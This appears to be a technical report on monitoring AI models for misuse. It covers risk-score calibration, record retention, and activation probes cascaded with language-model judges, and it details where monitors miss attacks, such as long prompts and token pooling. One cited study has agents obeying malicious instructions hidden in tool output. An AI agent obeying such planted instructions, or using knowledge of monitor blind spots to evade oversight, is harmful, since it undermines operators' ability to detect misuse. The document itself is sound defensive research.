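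Several measures reduce how much user data reviewers see. The operator can remove names and addresses before anyone reads a conversation. It can have a language model screen the reserve so that people read only the conversations that look suspicious, plus a few random ones to check the model. It can also send misuse written by its own testers through the live system and count how much the classifier flags. This measures recall without touching user data, but only for the kinds of misuse the testers thought of.

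An operator could store a reserve of 100,000 random low-score conversations for a limited time and search them automatically when it learns of a new technique. No person would need to read them, though the stored text could still be stolen or obtained through a court order.

The right size for the reserve depends mostly on how common misses are. A review of 1,000 random Bluesky posts found 21 violations that the moderation service had missed, and few other uses of 1,000 reviews would have been as informative. If misuse occurs in only 1 in 100,000 records, it makes sense to keep a small reserve to guard against a classifier that has stopped working, and to use most of the low-score reviews on records just below the cutoff, where misses are more likely.

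## How score calibration changes which records are kept

A risk score can rank conversations correctly and still be badly wrong about how likely each one is to be misuse. This error doesn't affect top-k retention with a single classifier, which uses only the ranking. Threshold retention, weighted sampling and any list that combines several classifiers also depend on the score values.

### Order and size

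Suppose a probe gives each conversation a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and the operator halves the score's log-odds, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, and converts the result back to a score. A score of 0.9 becomes 0.75, and 0.1 becomes 0.25. This rescaling is strictly increasing, so it keeps the conversations in the same order, and the 1,000 highest-scoring conversations are the same as before.

After calibration, a fixed threshold of 0.8 keeps only conversations with an original score of about 0.94 or higher. It drops those that originally scored between 0.80 and 0.94, which it kept before.

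Calibration can change a weighted sample even more. Suppose the hypothetical service's 10,090 flagged conversations all score 0.9, the other 9,989,910 all score 0.001, and the operator uses the scores as weights for a reservoir of 1,000. About 470 slots go to flagged conversations. Halving the log-odds of every score raises 0.001 to 0.031, and flagged conversations then get only about 24 slots, although the ranking hasn't changed.

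*Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) describes a system that uses scores only to decide what to examine first. Small language models score candidate pieces of source code for memory-safety bugs, and the system starts with the highest-scoring ones. It confirms a bug by analysing the surrounding code and reproducing the fault, so it never has to treat a score as a probability.

Models that rank well are often poorly calibrated. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models that decide when an AI assistant should offer help, and the model that ranked best was the worst calibrated. The threshold that kept false alarms to 2% varied more than threefold between the models. One model's F1 (a combination of precision and recall, here out of 100) fell by 28 points when it used another model's threshold. An operator that updates its probe but keeps the old threshold risks the same kind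 of loss.

The pattern also appears in guard models, language models that screen content for safety. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard ranked unsafe content well but was wrong with over 90% confidence more often than better calibrated guards. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that guard models tend to be overconfident and perform poorly on responses from a variety of language models. A service that replaces its main model may therefore need to recalibrate its guard model, even if the guard hasn't changed.

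*UniGuard* (2026) measured how calibration changes the share of cases a guard decides itself. The guard decides a case only when its confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise refers it to a person or a stronger model. With a threshold chosen on development data, the calibrated version decided about three quarters of the test cases from unfamiliar kinds of input, while the uncalibrated version decided about two fifths. The rest would go to reviewers, who might not have time for them.

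### Pooling two classifiers

The simplest way to fill one store from several classifiers is to rank all their scores together. Suppose a service has one classifier for cyber misuse and another for biological misuse. A conversation that scores 0.9 has a 5% chance of being real misuse if the score came from the cyber classifier and a 60% chance if it came from the biological one, perhaps because security professionals send many harmless requests that look like attacks. The table gives invented figures for a day on which the operator can keep 1,000 conversations. Conversations not shown in the table have lower scores and less than a 5% chance of being misuse.

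| Classifier | Score | Conversations | Share that is misuse | Kept by raw score | Kept after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.95 | 300 | 10% | 300 | 300 |
| Cyber | 0.9 | 680 | 5% | 680 | 280 |
| Biological | 0.95 | 5 | 80% | 5 | 5 |
| Biological | 0.9 | 15 | 60% | 15 | 15 |
| Biological | 0.8 | 50 | 30% | 0 | 50 |
| Biological | 0.7 | 100 | 15% | 0 | 100 |
| Biological | 0.6 | 250 | 8% | 0 | 250 |

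If the operator ranks conversations by raw score, the store holds 980 cyber conversations, of which 64 are misuse and 916 are false alarms, and only 13 cases of biological misuse. If the operator first replaces each score with the share of conversations at that score that are misuse, the store holds 44 cases of cyber misuse and 63 of biological misuse. The total number of misuse cases rises from 77 to 107.

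Each classifier needs its own conversion. A single rescaling of both would leave the pooled order as it was.

The recalibrated list contains the most cases but treats them all as equally serious. An operator that considers a biological case ten times as harmful as other cases can multiply its probability by ten before ranking, but this makes sense only if the scores are probabilities. Or it can give each classifier its own heap, which requires no calibration. In this example, two heaps of 500 would keep at least 103 cases, nearly as many as the recalibrated list. But an even split happens to suit these figures, and an operator without calibrated scores wouldn't know that.

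### Ties near the top

The sigmoid function turns inputs of 8 and 12 into 0.99966 and 0.999994, and both become 1.000 when rounded to three decimals. If a log stores only the rounded scores, rescaling cannot separate the tied conversations.

Language models that write out their scores as numbers produce far more ties. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked two such models for the probability that an email was phishing, using a public collection of 39,935 emails, about half of them phishing or spam. Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 different values and GPT-4o used 10. A version of BERT, a much smaller and older language model, used 1,176 after being trained for the task.

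The researchers wanted a false positive rate of at most 1%, but with Claude's scores, a threshold chosen on validation data gave 4%. Two standard recalibration methods also gave exactly 4%, because the threshold still fell between the same two of the 11 score values.

A method called conformal calibration did meet the target. It compares a new email's score $s$ with the scores $s_i$ of $n$ emails known to be harmless:

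$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

The system flags the email if $p$ is at most 1%. On average, this keeps the false positive rate within 1% if the $n$ emails come from the same mix as later harmless ones. It cut the rate for Claude to 0.8% but also reduced recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, it cut recall from 88.7% to 56.4% because the next available score was much too strict a threshold.

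Finer scores improved recall under conformal calibration. When Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o with some randomness and averaged three runs, the number of distinct scores rose from 33 to 105 and recall rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, with almost the same false positive rate.

The smallest possible value of $p$ is $1/(n+1)$. With the study's 2,000 harmless emails, that is about 0.05%, which would still allow about 5,000 false flags a day on ten million conversations. To limit false flags to 1,000 a day, an operator needs at least 9,999 harmless examples. These are easy to find, since a random sample of 10,000 conversations from the hypothetical log has only about a one in ten chance of including any misuse. An operator can therefore set a threshold that controls reviewers' workload without any examples of misuse, but would need such examples, which are scarce, to estimate the probability of misuse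 from a score.

### Why balanced test sets mislead

Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the conversations are misuse. A score of 0.9 is then nine times as common among misuse conversations as among harmless ones. In a log with base rate $\pi$, the odds of misuse at that score are $9\pi/(1-\pi)$. At the hypothetical service's base rate of 1 in 100,000, the probability of misuse is about 0.009%, or 1 in 11,000.

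In general, if $p$ is the probability in the log,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{s}{1-s} + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The last term is about −11.5 for this log, so a conversation would need a score of 0.99999 on the balanced scale to have a 50% chance of being misuse.

Some classifiers can't produce a score that high. For example, the guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) always gives log-odds between −10 and 10. If its scores were calibrated on a balanced test set, its highest possible score would mean about an 18% chance of misuse in the hypothetical log.

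A balanced test set also makes changes in the false positive rate hard to see. Bista and colleagues give the example of a company that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing, and uses a filter with 90% recall. If the false positive rate is 1.5% instead of the expected 1%, analysts have to read about 750 legitimate emails a day instead of 500. Precision on the company's email falls from about 48% to 38%. On a test set that is half phishing, it would fall only from 98.9% to 98.4%.

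Expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, doesn't help much. It groups records by score, measures the gap between the average score and the share of positives in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose the hypothetical service's flagged conversations all score 0.9, though under 1% of them are misuse, and all the others have accurate scores. The expected calibration error is only about 0.0009, because the flagged conversations are a thousandth of the log.

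The formula corrects for the base rate, but it assumes that harmless conversations in the test set get similar scores to harmless ones in the log. That assumption is often false, as the earlier experiment with hard negatives showed. An operator therefore needs labels from its own traffic to know what its scores mean.

### Refitting the scale

Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters:

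1. Convert each labelled record's score to log-odds, $z$.
2. Find the slope $a$ and intercept $b$ for which $\hat p = \sigma(az + b)$ makes the observed labels most likely.
3. Apply the formula to every record in the log.

*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) gives a version that uses the raw score in place of $z$. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) recommends log-odds when the input is already a probability. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), one group of decisions had a median confidence of 0.999, and the fit gave a slope of 0.25 and an intercept of −0.45. This lowers a confidence of 0.999 to 0.78 and a confidence of 0.9 to 0.52.

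Platt scaling can adjust for a different base rate because it has an intercept. Temperature scaling, a simpler method, only divides the log-odds by a constant, so a score of 0.5 always stays at 0.5.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of misuse never falls as the score rises:

1. Sort the labelled records by score and treat each as a block whose value is 1 for misuse or 0 for harmless.
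2. Wherever a block has a higher value than the next block up, merge the two and give the new block the average of its records.
3. Repeat until the values never fall.
4. Give each new record the value of the block its score falls in.

If six records have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 in order of score, the third and fourth merge, and the values become 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The curve now gives a 100% chance of misuse at the top, based on only two records. It also has flat steps, so thousands of conversations can get the same value. The operator should break these ties by the original score so that recalibration doesn't scramble a good ranking.

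Score bucketing divides the score range into fixed bands, labels a random sample from each and uses the share of misuse in the sample to estimate the probability of misuse in that band. It is the easiest method to explain and check, but a lower band can appear riskier than a higher one by chance. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* requires at least ten labelled records per band and notes that isotonic regression has no such safeguard.

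When positives are rare, a score band may contain too few of them to estimate its rate precisely. The hypothetical service's reviewers find about nine cases a day. Across ten bands of 100 conversations, that is less than one case per band, and if the bands were equally risky, about four would have none. Better scores would put more of the cases in the top band, but even five cases among 50 reviewed conversations are compatible with any rate from about 3% to 22%. This uncertainty affects the records that are most likely to be kept.

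Platt scaling fits one curve to all the scores, so the many harmless records with middling scores help determine the curve at the top, where data are sparse. This helps if the curve has the right shape and misleads otherwise. Adding misuse written by the operator's own testers provides more positive examples, but the curve then reflects the testers' requests rather than those of real users.

### The length effect

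A probe that scores every token has to combine thousands of scores into one. McKenzie and colleagues list several ways to do this, including the average, the maximum, and the highest average over any run of a fixed number of consecutive tokens. With a maximum, a longer conversation has more chances of a false alarm. If a harmless token exceeds the threshold with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ tokens does is

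$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is one in a million, a harmless conversation of 1,000 tokens exceeds the threshold 0.1% of the time, and one of 100,000 tokens exceeds it 9.5% of the time. The same score therefore means different things in short and long conversations.

Suppose 1% of ten million harmless conversations have 100,000 tokens each and the rest have 1,000 each. The long ones produce about 9,500 false alarms and the short ones about 9,900. If the operator stores activations for every token of a flagged conversation, the long ones take up 99% of the space that false alarms use.

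Token scores are only roughly independent. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that many probes give too much weight to technical vocabulary and so flag harmless conversations that use it. High token scores therefore come in clusters. If they always came in runs of ten, with the same overall rate, a conversation of 100,000 tokens would exceed the threshold only about 1% of the time. But the rate itself can be higher for some users. If a biology student's harmless tokens each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, 9.5% of the student's 1,000-token conversations would exceed it, as would almost all of those with 100,000 tokens.

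Averaging over all tokens has the opposite fault. If 100 tokens in a conversation score 10 points above the rest, they raise the average by one point when the conversation has 1,000 tokens, but by only a hundredth of a point when it has 100,000. Averaging also doesn't always prevent false alarms. Kramár and colleagues found that probes using a weighted average flagged too many long contexts.

An operator can set a separate threshold for each range of conversation lengths. To lower the false alarm rate to 0.1% for 100,000-token conversations, the operator would need a threshold that only one in 100 million harmless tokens exceeds, which would also miss more of the misuse in long conversations. Fitting a separate calibration curve for each range gives more information but divides the few positives even further.

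### Lost precision and lost records

A miscalibrated score makes a properly weighted estimate less precise but does not bias it. Suppose 1,000 cyber conversations and 1,000 biological ones all have a score of 0.9, but 5% of the cyber conversations and 60% of the biological ones are misuse, for a total of 650 cases. If the operator trusts the scores, it reviews 200 conversations with equal probability, and its estimate averages 650 with a standard deviation of about 76. If it knows the true rates and uses the square-root rule, it reviews about 45 cyber and 155 biological conversations, and its estimate still averages 650 but with a standard deviation of about 66.

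In the pooled example, by contrast, keeping the 1,000 highest raw scores permanently loses 50 cases of biological misuse. A threshold of 0.9 would lose the same 50. In a weighted sample, a record has zero probability of being included only if its score rounds to zero.

*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) tested calibration and weighted sampling together on image classifiers. The goal was to estimate a classifier's F1 for rare categories, such as one of the thousand categories in the photo collection ImageNet, with as few labels as possible. The method first chooses ten images to label, using a rough calibration based on the classifier's own predictions. It then fits an isotonic curve to the labels, uses the curve to choose the next images, and repeats these steps, doubling the batch size each time.

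On about a million images, the F1 estimate (on a scale from 0 to 1) was typically off by less than 0.1 with fewer than 100 labels. An earlier weighted method that used the uncalibrated scores had slightly less bias but a larger overall error, consistent with the theory. Labelling only the highest-scoring images did badly because it missed the false negatives. Calibration alone did no better than a plain random sample when fewer than 100 labels were drawn uniformly.

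Isotonic regression worked better than Platt scaling in these tests, even with only tens of labels. Poms and colleagues point out that earlier work favouring simple scaling used fairly balanced categories and thousands of labels. The advantage of isotonic regression may not hold for misuse, because an ImageNet category is about 100 times as common as misuse is in the hypothetical log.

Poms and colleagues also sample at first only from the images with the highest scores, up to six times as many as the classifier labels positive, and widen the range in later rounds. With 10,090 flagged conversations, the first round would cover up to about 60,500 of ten million. This method accepts a little bias in exchange for much less variance, which is reasonable when nearly all positives score high. It would be risky for an operator looking for misuse that its classifier fails to recognise, because those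 conversations may score low.

### Using old labels on new traffic

Labelling is expensive, so operators want to reuse a calibration curve from one month to the next. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) sets out what has to stay the same for this to work. It divides prevalence estimation into two phases. In the first, people label a sample from one dataset, and the analyst fits a curve that gives the share of positives at each score. The sample can favour high scores, as long as selection within each score is random. In the second, the analyst estimates the prevalence in a new dataset from its scores alone.

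One method for the second phase applies the old calibration curve to each new score and averages the results. It assumes that the curve is stable, so a score of 0.9 still means the same probability. A second method, the mixture model, takes the old score distributions for positives and negatives and finds the mix of the two that best matches the new scores. It assumes that both distributions are stable, though the prevalence may change. A third method, median sweep, makes the same assumption but estimates prevalence at many thresholds and takes the median.

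Wu and Resnick simulated datasets of 20,000 items. They labelled up to 2,000 items from the first dataset, where prevalence was between 20% and about 31%, and estimated prevalence in the second.

| What stayed the same | Classifier | True prevalence in second dataset | Estimate from old curve | Estimate from mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distributions | Strong | 60.0% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
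| Score distributions | Weak | 60.0% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

Each method was accurate when its assumption held. When the assumption was wrong, a strong classifier limited the error, but the results were useless with a weak one.

The choice matters greatly for rare misuse, even with a good classifier. If misuse at the hypothetical service rises from 100 to 1,000 cases a day, with the same techniques, the number of flags rises only from about 10,090 to 10,900, because most flags are false alarms. Applying the old curve gives an estimate of about 107 cases, which misses nearly all of the increase, while a mixture model with two score bands gives the correct 1,000. If instead misuse stays at 100 and the false positive rate drifts from 0.10% to 0.11%, the old curve gives about 109 cases, which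 is close to the true number, but the mixture model gives about 1,200, roughly a twelvefold overestimate.

Wu and Resnick suggest running two independent classifiers and preferring the assumption under which their estimates agree. Labelling a second sample from the new data is a more direct check, but in this example the sample would have to be very large.

They also tried both methods on comments about news stories in 2022. Paid workers had labelled about 1,150 comments from each of Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, all from August 2021. The classifier was Perspective API, a widely used service that scores how toxic a comment is. Its raw scores greatly overstated toxicity on all three platforms. A comment that scored 0.5 was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on the other two.

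In May 2022, Perspective API began to give many comments much lower scores. Toxicity estimates from the raw scores and the mixture model dropped sharply. Wu and Resnick had fitted a second curve for the new version, using the same labelled comments, and the estimates from the curves hardly moved. Actual toxicity probably didn't change much that week, so the curves look more trustworthy here. An operator can also fit a new curve whenever it updates a probe, but only if it has kept the labelled conversations or their activations for the new probe to score. Late in the year, the two methods disagreed about whether Twitter or Reddit was more toxic, and the disagreement was much larger than the sampling error.

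Pinterest uses score bucketing to measure its product experiments. Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, label one large sample with a language model and estimate the share of positives in each of ten score bands. For any group of users $S$, the estimated prevalence is then

$$\hat P(S) = \sum_b c_b(S)\,\hat P_b$$

where $c_b(S)$ is the share of the group's views that fall in band $b$ and $\hat P_b$ is the share of positives in that band. A new estimate needs no new labels. It does assume a stable calibration curve for every group.

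When the researchers sampled items in proportion to views, about 80% of the sample fell in the lowest score band and only about 2% in each band above 0.3. When they multiplied views by the score before sampling, every band held at least 7% of the sample.

Several experiments compared the method with fresh language-model labels. Pinterest altered the published figures for confidentiality. In one experiment, Pinterest filtered out items that scored above a threshold for one of two content categories.

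| Category | Measure | Without filter | With filter | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Fresh labels | 3.61% | 2.91% | −0.70 |
| First | Score bands | 3.81% | 2.78% | −1.03 |
| Second | Fresh labels | 1.32% | 1.01% | −0.31 |
| Second | Score bands | 1.36% | 0.87% | −0.49 |

Both measures showed a clear drop, but it looked about 50% larger with the score bands than with the fresh labels. Xu and colleagues say that all their score-band estimates fall within the 95% intervals of the fresh labels, but one estimate, 0.87%, is just outside its interval of 0.91% to 1.11%. One likely reason for the larger drop is that the filter and the measurement used the same score. Removing high-scoring items lowers the score-band estimate even if their replacements contain violations that the score can't detect. Xu and colleagues warn against "grading our own homework" in this way. For the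 same reason, the operator of a misuse log shouldn't judge a new blocking rule by the score that triggers it.

The method correctly found no effect when Pinterest changed only the icon on a menu. In a third experiment, the fresh labels showed a drop from 3.83% to 3.67%, which wasn't statistically significant, while the score bands showed a small drop day after day and a p-value near zero. The daily comparison is more sensitive because it uses the same curve for both groups every day and ignores the curve's uncertainty. However, if the curve is wrong for one of the groups, it is wrong in the same direction every day, and that error adds to the evidence for an effect in the test. Score drift, which Pinterest has studied in simulation, causes the same problem if it affects one group more than the other.

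## Experiments with activation probes as a first filter for misuse

Activation probes take little compute but make many mistakes, so most experiments use them as a first filter and then have a language model check some of the conversations. The results depend heavily on how the probe combines its token scores, which conversations go to the language model, and how closely the test data resembles real traffic.

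### From token scores to one record score

Let $z_j = w^\top x_j + b$ be the score that a linear probe gives token $j$. Mean pooling averages these scores, a maximum takes the highest, and a rolling window takes the highest average over any run of $T$ consecutive tokens:

$$s = \max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} z_{i+t}$$

An attention probe learns two vectors. One, $v$, scores each token, and the other, $q$, sets how much the token counts:

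$$s = \frac{\sum_j e^{q^\top x_j}\, v^\top x_j}{\sum_j e^{q^\top x_j}}$$

In one example from McKenzie and colleagues, the probe gave the word "jammer" a high danger score, but it gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the request as harmless.

A made-up example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose 50 consecutive tokens about an attack score 4 each in one conversation, and a single technical term scores 4 in a harmless one. All other tokens score −2. The attention probe gives each token that scores 4 twenty times the weight of any other token.

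| Conversation | Mean | Attention | Maximum | 40-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, 1,000 tokens | −1.70 | 1.08 | 4 | 4 |
| Same attack, 100,000 tokens | −2.00 | −1.94 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless, 1,000 tokens | −1.99 | −1.88 | 4 | −1.85 |

With a threshold of 0, only the window classifies all three conversations correctly. But if the 50 attack tokens in the first conversation were spread out evenly, no window would hold more than two of them, and the highest-scoring window would score −1.70. The attention probe would still score 1.08 because it ignores the tokens' positions.

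To stop a harmful answer midway, a service needs a score after every token. Cunningham and colleagues use an exponential moving average, which mixes each new token's score with the running average. This requires storing only one number between tokens, whereas a window requires storing every score in it.

### Invented training data, mostly real test data

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes entirely on synthetic text. They had GPT-4o describe high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then write messages for each situation in four languages and a range of lengths and tones. They removed ambiguous examples and those whose label could be guessed from a few words. The probes used activations from one middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model.

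The researchers tested the probes on 6,461 examples from six other datasets, only one of which was synthetic. The examples included medical notes, statements about mental health and prompts that people wrote to provoke bad answers. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters that the researchers had trained for the task. The millionfold saving in computation comes from the attention probe needing about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion.

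The probe looks weaker at low false positive rates. At 1%, the best language model found 55% of the high-stakes cases and the probe found 43%.

Attention and mean pooling did better overall than the maximum or the rolling window. The researchers think this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Single words could still cause errors in their probe. It classified a question about using an emergency exit to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, but not when they removed the word "emergency".

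GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and the researchers again dropped the examples it found ambiguous. They checked some of the labels by hand and found good agreement. Live traffic includes ambiguous cases, so I expect a lower AUROC there.

### A high AUROC with few detections

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested activation monitors on medical inputs from the same benchmark. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.945 but found only half of the high-stakes inputs when Gao set its threshold to keep false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence.

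Part of the trouble was the threshold, which was stricter than intended. The actual false alarm rate was about 1%, which seems to be three of about 302 harmless inputs. Gao had only 69 harmless examples for setting the threshold, so the only way to certify a 5% rate was to use the highest score among them. The number of harmless examples needed to certify a false alarm rate $\alpha$ with 95% confidence is at least

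$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

For 5% this is 59. An operator that wants at most 1,000 false alarms from ten million conversations needs a rate of 0.01%, and so about 30,000 harmless examples. (The conformal method described earlier needs only 9,999, because it controls the false alarm rate on average and makes no promise about any particular threshold.)

More examples wouldn't have helped in another of Gao's tests, where monitors had to predict whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The agent tried each task ten times, and an alarm on any attempt counted. At a threshold meant for 5% false alarms, one monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed, even though its AUROC on single attempts was 0.92. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant for 10%, gave false alarms in 19% and 20% of cases. If a threshold for retaining records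 were off by that much, it would store about twice as many harmless runs as planned.

A probe can also improve among the records it scores highest while its AUROC falls. In a refusal-prediction task, Gao retrained a probe for false alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its false alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This was an exploratory test on data Gao had already examined, and a version aimed at 5% had much worse recall. Still, an operator choosing between probes for top-k retention should compare their recall at the share of traffic it can keep.

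### Million-token prompts

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short, and deliberately tested them on different material. The ordinary traffic in the test came from a different Google product and contained only coding requests. Other test sets contained conversations that became malicious over several turns, or long prompts made by placing a request before, after or among whole code repositories. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

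They chose each probe's threshold on separate validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The last column gives the error across all test sets, weighted the same way.

| Classifier | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
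| Linear, mean pooling | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 38.1% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.0% |

The probe adds up the results of separate scorers, called "heads". Rolling attention takes an attention-weighted average inside each ten-token window and keeps the highest average.

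The pattern matches the made-up example. The attention probe flagged none of the long ordinary prompts and missed 88% of the long attacks, which contradicts the paper's statement that attention probes flag too many long prompts. Probes that take a maximum did flag too many, but the rate varied a lot between them. Another version, also trained and run with a maximum, flagged 7.8% of long ordinary prompts.

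An attention probe trained on long prompts also fixed the problem, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but training was 22 times as expensive. A third approach was an automated search with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. It tried about 2,500 probe designs. The best one flagged only 0.1% of short ordinary prompts and missed 9.7% of short attacks and 4.8% of long ones. Its overall error was about the same as rolling attention's.

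The disagreement with McKenzie and colleagues seems to be due to long context. Their texts were short, and their best probes used attention. Kramár and colleagues also found attention probes among the best on public datasets where training and test examples came from the same source.

Adding an instruction after the user's message and reading the activations there can also help a probe with unfamiliar material. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) credits Tillman and Mossing with showing that describing the task improves monitoring on new kinds of data. The model processes the added text using a temporary copy of its working memory, so the text doesn't affect the answer. An operator that stores ordinary activations and scores them later would have to run the model again to use this method.

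### What the second classifier sees

Kramár and colleagues combined their probe with Gemini in a cascade with two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{misuse} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

To choose the thresholds, they start by sending every conversation to the language model. They then return conversations to the probe, working inward from both ends of the score range and always taking from the end where each avoided call to the language model adds the least error. Sometimes this reduces the error, because the probe is right about some conversations that the language model gets wrong.

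The best cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The lower figure fits the cost better unless those prompts were unusually short, but the saving is large either way. The improvement in accuracy is less certain because the error bars are wide and the researchers traced the cost curve on the test data.

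McKenzie and colleagues instead ranked all the conversations by probe score, sent those closest to the median to a language model, and averaged the probe's and the model's scores. On their test sets, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model did as well on the 40% of cases nearest the median as on all of them.

Sending the language model the conversations with probe scores closest to the median works when half the examples are positive, because the median then falls roughly where the two classes meet. In a misuse log, the median conversation is plainly harmless. The operator would have to send at least 99.8% of the traffic to the language model to include a conversation in the top 0.1% of scores.

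The upper threshold in the Gemini cascade is also doubtful for rare misuse. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, even the records with very high probe scores may be mostly false alarms, so it is probably better to send all of those records to the second classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues use an activation probe to score every exchange with the model. Exchanges that score above a single threshold go to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the log-odds from both, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier.

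Keeping the probe's score and averaging it with a text classifier's helps because the two make different mistakes. On about 7,000 attempts by hired testers to get weapons information, the scores of the probe and a text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. Averaging the scores of the probe and the small classifier let fewer harmful answers through than averaging those of the two text classifiers, even though the two text classifiers take more compute to run.

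For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, or 550,000 of every ten million conversations. The combined score flagged the 0.05% mentioned earlier, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe escalated. The probe's main advantage here was its lower compute use, because the same paper's earlier cascade, whose first stage was a small language model, flagged 0.036% of traffic but used about eight times as much compute.

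### Dangerous words in harmless conversations

Cunningham and colleagues also noticed that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. The way they trained it may partly explain this.

Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score after every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%. To avoid this, they average the scores over 16-token windows and weight the loss at each position by

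$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the average for the window ending at token $t$ and $\tau$ is a constant, which they set to 1. A window scoring 4 then counts about 400 times as much as one scoring −2. The probe can score the shared paragraph as harmless at almost no penalty, but its training depends largely on the few windows with the highest scores.

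*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, an April 2026 paper by a team that includes two of the same researchers, argues that this is why probes give too much weight to technical vocabulary. The earlier training data already included many harmless scientific conversations, so the paper tries to fix the problem by changing how the probe combines evidence.

The new method makes two changes:

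1. It averages the eight highest-scoring windows during training, so that a prediction of harm needs support from several windows.
2. It adds a penalty when the scores of suspicious windows in a harmless conversation vary widely, which discourages isolated spikes.

The penalty applies only to harmless examples. Applying it to harmful conversations, which can have evidence in several separate places, made detection worse.

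The paper reports a 35.55% improvement in recall at a 1% false positive rate over strong earlier probes of this kind. AUROC rose much less, from 97.4% to about 98.2%. In tests on chemical weapons, the method also beat the earlier Anthropic design on all three models tried. McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes data has shorter conversations, of about 300 tokens instead of 3,000. On this data, the method was slightly better than the Anthropic design but up to 1.4 points behind the best alternative on a measure that emphasises low false positive rates.

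The eight-window requirement doesn't ensure that the evidence comes from several places. A new window starts at every token, so each token belongs to 16 windows, and one technical term can raise all eight of the highest-scoring windows. Much of the protection against isolated spikes may therefore come from the penalty. Windows that didn't overlap would be a stricter test.

The measured false positive rate also depends on the choice of harmless examples. One of the two biology tests took its 11,000 harmless examples from WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. A probe with a 1% false positive rate on those conversations could have a much higher rate on conversations with biologists. The other test used conversations about biology for both its harmful and harmless examples, which is closer to the problem the method is meant to solve.

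### Sparse autoencoders and readable rules

A reviewer can't tell from an ordinary probe's weights why it flagged a conversation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts an activation vector into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any token. People can often attach a description to a feature, such as "mentions of explosives", so a probe built on features is easier to inspect. However, such probes don't consistently outperform probes on raw activations, and the autoencoder takes up memory.

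*GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) reduces the whole classifier to a short logical rule. Each feature becomes a yes-or-no value for whether it was active on the last token, anywhere in the text, or at least twice. The rule combines these values with AND, OR, NOT and exclusive OR. For example, it might flag a text if feature A or feature B is active and feature C is not.

To build a rule, the system ranks the features by how differently they occur in positive and negative examples and keeps the highest-ranked ones. It then generates candidate rules in three ways: converting a trained linear classifier into logic gates, searching directly for short formulas, and training a network of adjustable gates. It selects the most accurate candidate within a size limit.

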